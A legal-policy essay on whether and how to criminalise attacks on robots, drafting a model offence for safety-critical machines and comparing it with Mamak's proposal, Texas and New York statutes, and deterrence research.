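Mamak drafted such an offence in one sentence in *Should violence against robots be banned?*: "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." He modelled it on Polish bans on swearing, drinking and indecency in public. People may do these things at home, and the bans only spare passers-by something unpleasant. Mamak would punish only intentional violence, with a reprimand or a fine and no criminal record. He chose appearance as the test because anyone can see whether a robot looks alive, but a stranger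 often can't tell what social role it has.

The test may exclude one of Mamak's own examples, a K5 security robot in California that a drunk person knocked over and repeatedly kicked. Mamak rejects the view that people should be free to do this, but the K5 is an egg-shaped machine on wheels with no face or limbs, so a court could well find that it isn't lifelike. He also says that the ban would not cover artistic performances, but its wording contains no exception for them or for someone who is rescuing a child.

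### A model offence

Nobody has shown that cruelty to robots makes people crueller, and no robot now on sale is a strong candidate for having feelings. The best reason for a new offence is that some machines do work on which other people's health or safety depends, and those people usually can't sue when someone interrupts it. An offence based on that reason might read:

> *Interfering with a protected machine*
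>
> 1. A person commits an offence if, without the operator's consent and knowing that people's health or safety depends on a protected machine's work, the person intentionally
>    - damages it, disables it or sets it adrift;
>    - erases or alters software or data that it needs for that work; or
>    - refuses to let it pass after a police officer or the operator has explained that a patient or a rescue is waiting for it.
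> 2. A protected machine is one that carries the official mark and is treating patients, delivering medical supplies, taking part in a rescue, or collecting measurements for public forecasts or hazard warnings.
> 3. Neither ownership nor the operator's consent is a defence for a person who acts to keep someone from treatment, rescue or a warning.
> 4. A person commits no offence under this law by
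>    - using an emergency stop, for any reason;
>    - using force that the person reasonably believes necessary to protect someone from injury, even if the belief is mistaken; or
>    - clearing the way as an emergency worker on duty.
> 5. The maximum penalty is a fine of $1,000 or six months in jail, and may not exceed the maximum for a basic assault.
> 6. Operators must report every known attack on a protected machine and every injury that such a machine causes. The offence expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

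The text never uses the word "robot", which might exclude useful machines that have little independence, such as moored buoys. In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) argue that there may be no right legal definition of the word, and that lawmakers should "regulate verbs, not nouns". They would leave any necessary definitions to regulators, who can revise them more easily than a legislature can. A regulator could therefore decide which machines carry the mark.

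A precise definition can still cover the wrong machines. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2026) defines delivery robots by their purpose of carrying property, their weight (up to 400 pounds without cargo) and their ability to navigate. That works for traffic rules, but a protection law that used this definition would put a robot carrying blood in the same class as one carrying a meal.

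The prohibited conduct includes erasure because a person can stop a machine from working without physically damaging it, and English criminal damage law, for example, requires physical impairment. The offence doesn't cover insults or a kick that has no effect. The wording on the operator's consent allows a police commander to send a robot into a basement where someone may shoot it.

A person commits the crime only if they act intentionally and know what the machine is for. A crew whose net gets tangled in a buoy may owe compensation but commits no crime. The official mark helps prove knowledge, because a defendant who cut open a machine with a large, familiar symbol on its side would struggle to convince a jury that he didn't know its purpose.

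The clause on owners borrows from New York Penal Law's *Criminal mischief in the fourth degree*, under which a person who disables a phone or similar equipment to stop someone from calling for help can be convicted even if he owns it. Under the clause, a man who owned the robot that brought his wife's medicine couldn't lawfully disable it to keep the medicine from her. Owners could otherwise do what they liked with their robots.

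The penalty is low because prosecutors could still charge someone who wrecks an expensive machine with ordinary vandalism. New York Penal Law's *Criminal mischief in the second degree* makes intentional damage of more than $1,500 a class D felony, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The model offence is for cases in which the damage costs little to repair but the loss of service is serious, as when someone wipes a rescue robot's maps.

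*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a reason to have no such statute. It argues that forecasts about technology are unreliable and that early laws have hidden costs, such as biased enforcement and capture of the regulator by industry. Capture is a danger here because delivery companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for the mark on their robots. The expiry date limits the damage if they succeed, and the reports would show legislators whether the offence had been useful.

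### Three existing templates

A drafter can use existing laws and proposals as models. Texas has an animal cruelty law and makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring devices in care homes, and New York legislators have proposed heavier penalties for attacks like those on Tesla cars.

| | Texas animal cruelty law | Texas monitoring-device offence | New York bill S7271 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what it protects | Animals | Residents of care homes | Property that someone damages for political reasons |
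| Whose consent matters | The owner's, for killing but not for torture | The resident's or guardian's | The property owner's |
| Safety exception in the text | Fear of injury by a dangerous wild animal | None | None, though a reasonable belief in a right to do the damage excuses it |
| Grade | Misdemeanor to second-degree felony | Class B misdemeanor | Class E felony |

A 2025 Texas Legislature bill, *relating to the prosecution of the offense of cruelty to nonlivestock animals*, sets out several different protections in the animal cruelty law. No one, including the owner, may torture an animal. Killing an animal without the owner's consent is a separate offence, which works much like a property rule. Anyone with custody of an animal also has a duty to maintain it by providing necessary food, water, care and shelter.

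The ban on torture would be hard to apply to robots because Texas defines torture in terms of pain and suffering. If a drafter replaced pain with the appearance of pain, the law would cover toys that whimper. The duty of care would also be hard to copy. When the servers for a Moxie companion robot shut down, its owner can't restart them and the robot feels nothing, whereas a starving dog suffers whether or not its owner is poor.

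A cruelty law has to exempt many ordinary activities. *Tex. Penal Code Section 42.092* provides a defence for genuine scientific experiments, and the Texas Penal Code's *Cruelty to Nonlivestock Animals* lists exceptions for hunting, fishing, trapping, wildlife control and farming. A robot version would need its own exceptions, starting with product testing, robot-fighting contests, repair and recycling. In 2025 Texas also extended the offence to people who act with criminal negligence, according to Saputo Law's *Cruelty to Nonlivestock Animals*. If a robot law copied that change, a hospital visitor who carelessly shoved a robot out of a doorway could be guilty of a crime.

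The monitoring-device offence is a better model. It applies in state-run homes for people with intellectual disabilities, where a resident or guardian may have a camera installed to detect abuse. Texas Health & Safety Code's *Interference with Device; Criminal Penalty* (2013) punishes anyone who intentionally "hampers, obstructs, tampers with, or destroys" the device or a recording it has made. The offence protects the camera only because a vulnerable person relies on it.

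Consent must come from the resident or a representative, regardless of who paid for the camera. A nurse has a defence if a resident asks her to cover the lens during washing, but not if the home's manager tells her to cover it. A law on assistive robots could use the same rule and let the person who depends on an exoskeleton or a feeding robot decide who may switch it off. The rule wouldn't work for a surgical robot because the patient is unconscious, so the model offence refers to the operator's consent.

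The Texas offence has no exception for emergencies, and a robot law should have one. A nurse who knocks the camera aside to reach a choking resident has intentionally tampered with it, and she would have to rely on the general defence of necessity.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7271* (2025) followed vandalism of Tesla cars, dealerships and charging stations by people angry at Elon Musk, but its text mentions neither Tesla nor cars. It would raise any intentional damage to third-degree criminal mischief if the person did it to promote or suppress a political ideology, or "as an expression of political ideology". NewsNation's *New York bills would protect Tesla owners, target Tesla dominance* gives the possible sentence as one to four years in prison and reports that the bill's sponsors couldn't name an attack on a Tesla or its owner in their own districts. The Senate's page lists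 the bill as still in committee.

The bill would change less than its sponsors suggest. New York Penal Law already makes intentional damage of more than $250 a class E felony (*Criminal mischief in the third degree*), and repainting a keyed car door can easily cost more than that. The bill would mainly affect people who did less than $250 of damage while making a political point, such as someone who scratched an anti-AI slogan on a delivery robot's lid.

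A second New York bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the penal law* (2025), would raise penalties for damage to car dealerships and factories. Under the bill, each offence would count as "one category higher", and the new grades are then listed. The grade listed for the least serious offence is a class B misdemeanor, but that offence is already a class A misdemeanor under New York Penal Law's *Criminal Mischief and Related Offenses*, so the bill would lower the penalty instead of raising it. The listed grades apply when the damaged property "is a motor vehicle dealership", which the bill defines as a building or lot. A defence lawyer could argue that the cars parked there aren't covered.

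Bills that single out one kind of property make more sense when people's safety depends on that property. Delaware's Senate passed a bill in 2026 that would make it a felony to damage an emergency vehicle if the damage exceeds $5,000 or puts the vehicle temporarily out of service, according to Delaware House Republicans' *People Intentionally Damaging Emergency Vehicles Could Face Stiffer Repercussions Under Bill* (2026). Someone who lets the air out of an ambulance's tyres does little damage but leaves the next patient waiting. California similarly raises the penalty for tampering with a vehicle adapted for a disabled person, as Los Angeles Criminal Lawyer's *California Vehicle Code § 42002.5 VC* explains.

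### The deterrence arithmetic

Legislators tend to respond to a publicised attack by proposing a heavier penalty. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) traces the standard economic model of deterrence to the economist Gary Becker. In this model, a penalty deters people when the expected penalty, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what they gain from the offence.

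Suppose courts convict one attacker in a hundred and fine him $1,000. The expected penalty is 0.01 × $1,000 = $10. Doubling either the fine or the chance of conviction raises it to $20. Neither change would deter a purely calculating person offered $100 to kick a robot, as in Ouellette's survey of students, because he would still expect to gain $80.

On these figures a legislature should double the fine, since changing a number in a statute costs almost nothing and catching twice as many people is expensive. But being caught has consequences besides the fine. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, points out that an arrest can bring the disapproval of family and friends and a loss of social and economic standing, whatever the court does later. Suppose the attacker considers those consequences as bad as losing $500, and that every arrest leads to a conviction.

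| Policy | Chance of arrest | Fine | Expected cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | 1% | $1,000 | $15 |
| Double the fine | 1% | $2,000 | $25 |
| Double detection | 2% | $1,000 | $30 |
| Ten times the detection, a tenth of the fine | 10% | $100 | $60 |

The last policy has the same expected fine as present law, $10, but four times the expected cost, because the attacker is ten times as likely to face the embarrassment. Durlauf and Nagin compare prison policies similarly, holding constant the chance of punishment multiplied by the length of the sentence and asking which combination of the two works best.

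Research on actual offenders supports putting detection first. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) concludes that the chance of being caught deters people far more than the punishment does, partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), Tyler likewise argues that the most important factor is how certain people think punishment is. He adds that deterrence is a costly way to gain a little compliance.

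Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies found no convincing drop in offending when young people reached the age at which adult courts could sentence them. California's "three strikes" law reduced arrests by about 20% among people who faced a very long sentence for their next serious crime, although the cost of keeping them in prison probably far exceeded the benefit. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay. A penalty therefore has to be unpleasant enough to matter, but it doesn't have to be severe.

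Harsher penalties sometimes reduce offending, depending on the kind of penalty. In July 2022 the Australian state of Queensland sharply raised its speeding fines. The penalty for driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit also rose from one point to three, and drivers who get 12 points in three years can lose their licence. Gauriot and Wisniewska compared drivers whom fixed cameras had caught shortly before and after the change. Reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%, among those who faced both the higher fine and the extra points.

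They found no comparable effect among drivers who faced only higher fines, even though some fines rose by more than A$400. A year after the change, two-thirds of surveyed drivers couldn't identify the new lowest speeding bracket. The extra points also led more people to name somebody else as the driver when a mobile camera caught their car, so a harsher penalty can encourage people to shift the blame.

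None of this research was about robots, and a drunk person who kicks one may not consider the risk of punishment at all. But the research suggests that a legislature worried about attacks on delivery robots should consider reporting before fines. Suppose operators report 5% of attacks and the police identify the attacker in a fifth of the reported cases. An attacker then has a 1% chance of being caught. If operators reported half of all attacks and the police still identified the attacker in a fifth of reported cases, the chance would be 10%, and the expected value of a $1,000 fine would rise from $10 to $100. With a 1% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be $10,000 to have the same expected value.

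Operators' cameras already record most of the necessary footage, but giving the police more of it would add to suspicions of surveillance. The model offence requires reports only for protected machines, and a legislature could limit the footage shared to the minutes around an attack.

NIJ found no evidence that raising the likelihood of conviction or imprisonment, as opposed to capture, improves deterrence. Spending on extra prosecutors for robot cases would therefore probably deter fewer people than spending on clear photographs of suspects and police visits to them.

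### Six test cases

The table compares the outcomes of six cases under the model offence and under ordinary property law, meaning the rules against damaging or stealing other people's property.

| Case | Under the model offence | Does ordinary property law already give the right result? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone kicks over a robot that is delivering lunch | No offence, because it isn't a protected machine | Yes. Vandalism law covers any damage |
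| A protester peacefully blocks a delivery robot | No offence | Yes. She damages nothing and takes nothing |
| A firefighter breaks a robotaxi's window to keep the car off a hose | No offence | Usually, through fire crews' powers or the defence of necessity |
| An owner smashes his own companion robot | No offence | Yes, on present evidence |
| A fishing crew cuts a tsunami buoy loose | An offence, if the crew knew what the buoy was for | Only partly. The law may not apply at sea, and may count only the repair cost |
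| A nurse stops a surgical robot during an operation | No offence, even if she was mistaken | Yes. Stopping the robot doesn't damage it |

Small changes to the facts would alter some of these results. If the kicked robot carried the official mark and was taking blood to a hospital, the attacker would commit the new offence. Under ordinary law, he might have to pay only for a cracked lid, even though a patient had waited an hour for a transfusion. If the protester stood in front of that robot, she would commit an offence only if someone told her about the patient and she then refused to move. This law would not stop Carolyn Marvin from continuing to block robots that carry restaurant meals.

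Existing vehicle laws treat a blockade differently from state to state. Delaware Code's *Injuring vehicle or obstructing its operation* forbids people to wilfully "interfere with or prevent the running or operation" of a vehicle, which seems wide enough to cover a person standing in front of one. Florida Statutes' *Tampering with or interfering with motor vehicles or trailers* applies only if the interference impairs the vehicle's mechanical functions, or unloads or damages its cargo, which a peaceful protester does not do. These laws may not apply to delivery robots, because a state can classify them as something other than vehicles. Louisiana Legislature's *Act 437 (HB 606)* (2026), for example, treats a delivery robot's operation like that of a pedestrian or cyclist, with some exceptions.

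The firefighter would rarely need the new exception, since a robotaxi isn't a protected machine. New York's vandalism law, the Penal Law's *Criminal Mischief in the Fourth Degree* (2019), also excuses anyone with reasonable grounds to believe they had a right to do the damage. But a firefighter shouldn't have to work out during a fire which machines the new law covers.

People who accept the argument from cruelty will disagree with the result for the owner. Mamak's draft would punish him for smashing the robot in a park if it looked alive, but not for smashing it at home while a million people watched online, because the ban covers only physical public places. If the companion robot belonged to the man's wife or flatmate, smashing it would be ordinary criminal damage.

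The data buoy is the only one of the six cases in which a new offence clearly helps. If the crew destroys a buoy worth $300,000, ordinary law already treats the loss as serious, at least near the coast. If another ship finds the buoy undamaged a week later, the only physical damage may be the loss of a length of rope, even though the coast had no buoy that week. A national legislature would also have to extend the offence to its own ships on the high seas, as the Pacific tuna commission's rule requires of its members.

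The model offence exempts every use of an emergency stop, so the nurse's reason for stopping the robot does not matter. Ordinary criminal law would still apply if she meant to hurt the patient.

### Common drafting faults

Applying a definition to ordinary objects can show that it is too vague. Froomkin's working definition of a robot, which Mamak quotes, has three elements: a sensor, a program that decides how to respond, and some ability to affect the outside world. A supermarket's automatic door has all three, although Froomkin thought the definition relatively narrow and probably not inclusive enough. A law that combined this definition with a ban on violence against robots would therefore cover a customer who kicked the door when it stuck. Casey and Lemley warn that California's legislature defined "bot" so broadly that the word might cover a person with a smartphone.

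A drafter can look for a missing safety exception by checking how the text would apply to the woman who breaks a delivery robot with a brick to free a child. Mamak's wording would cover her act if the robot looked alive. General defences would probably protect her, but an incomplete list of exceptions can be worse than none. The Texas cruelty law expressly mentions fear of dangerous wild animals. If a robot law expressly protected only people who feared "dangerous robots", a prosecutor could argue that the legislature had deliberately left out people who feared an ordinary robot.

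Laws that punish protest often use verbs such as "obstruct", "hamper" or "interfere" without requiring any damage. The word "obstructs" is useful in the Texas monitoring-device offence, because hanging a coat over a camera defeats its purpose. In a law on sidewalk robots, the same word would make it an offence to deliberately stand still in front of one, and possibly for a wheelchair user to refuse to back down a ramp.

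A law can also punish protest through its rule on motive, as S7271 would. Three men filmed their attack on a delivery robot in Sacramento and gave the video an anti-AI caption. If they had done $200 of damage, that caption could have turned a misdemeanor into a felony under S7271, while men who did the same for fun would have faced the lower charge. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the US Supreme Court allowed a longer sentence for a man who had chosen his victim by race. S7271 goes further by making the expression of an ideology a ground for the heavier charge, and a court might well strike that part down.

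Penalties for damaging a machine can exceed those for hurting a person, because legislatures grade the two kinds of offence separately. In New York, intentionally injuring someone is usually a class A misdemeanor, with a maximum of 364 days in jail, unless the injury is serious or the attacker uses a weapon. Intentionally doing $251 of damage to a robot is a class E felony, with a maximum of four years. The bill on dealerships would make damaging one with explosives, which is criminal mischief in the first degree, a class A felony, the class that includes murder.

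The model offence wouldn't add to this imbalance, but it wouldn't remove it either, since prosecutors could still choose the ordinary vandalism charge for an expensive machine. A drafter can check any proposed penalty by comparing it with the maximum for basic assault. If the robot penalty is higher, a man who punched a delivery company's technician and then kicked over her robot could face more time in prison for the kick than for the punch.
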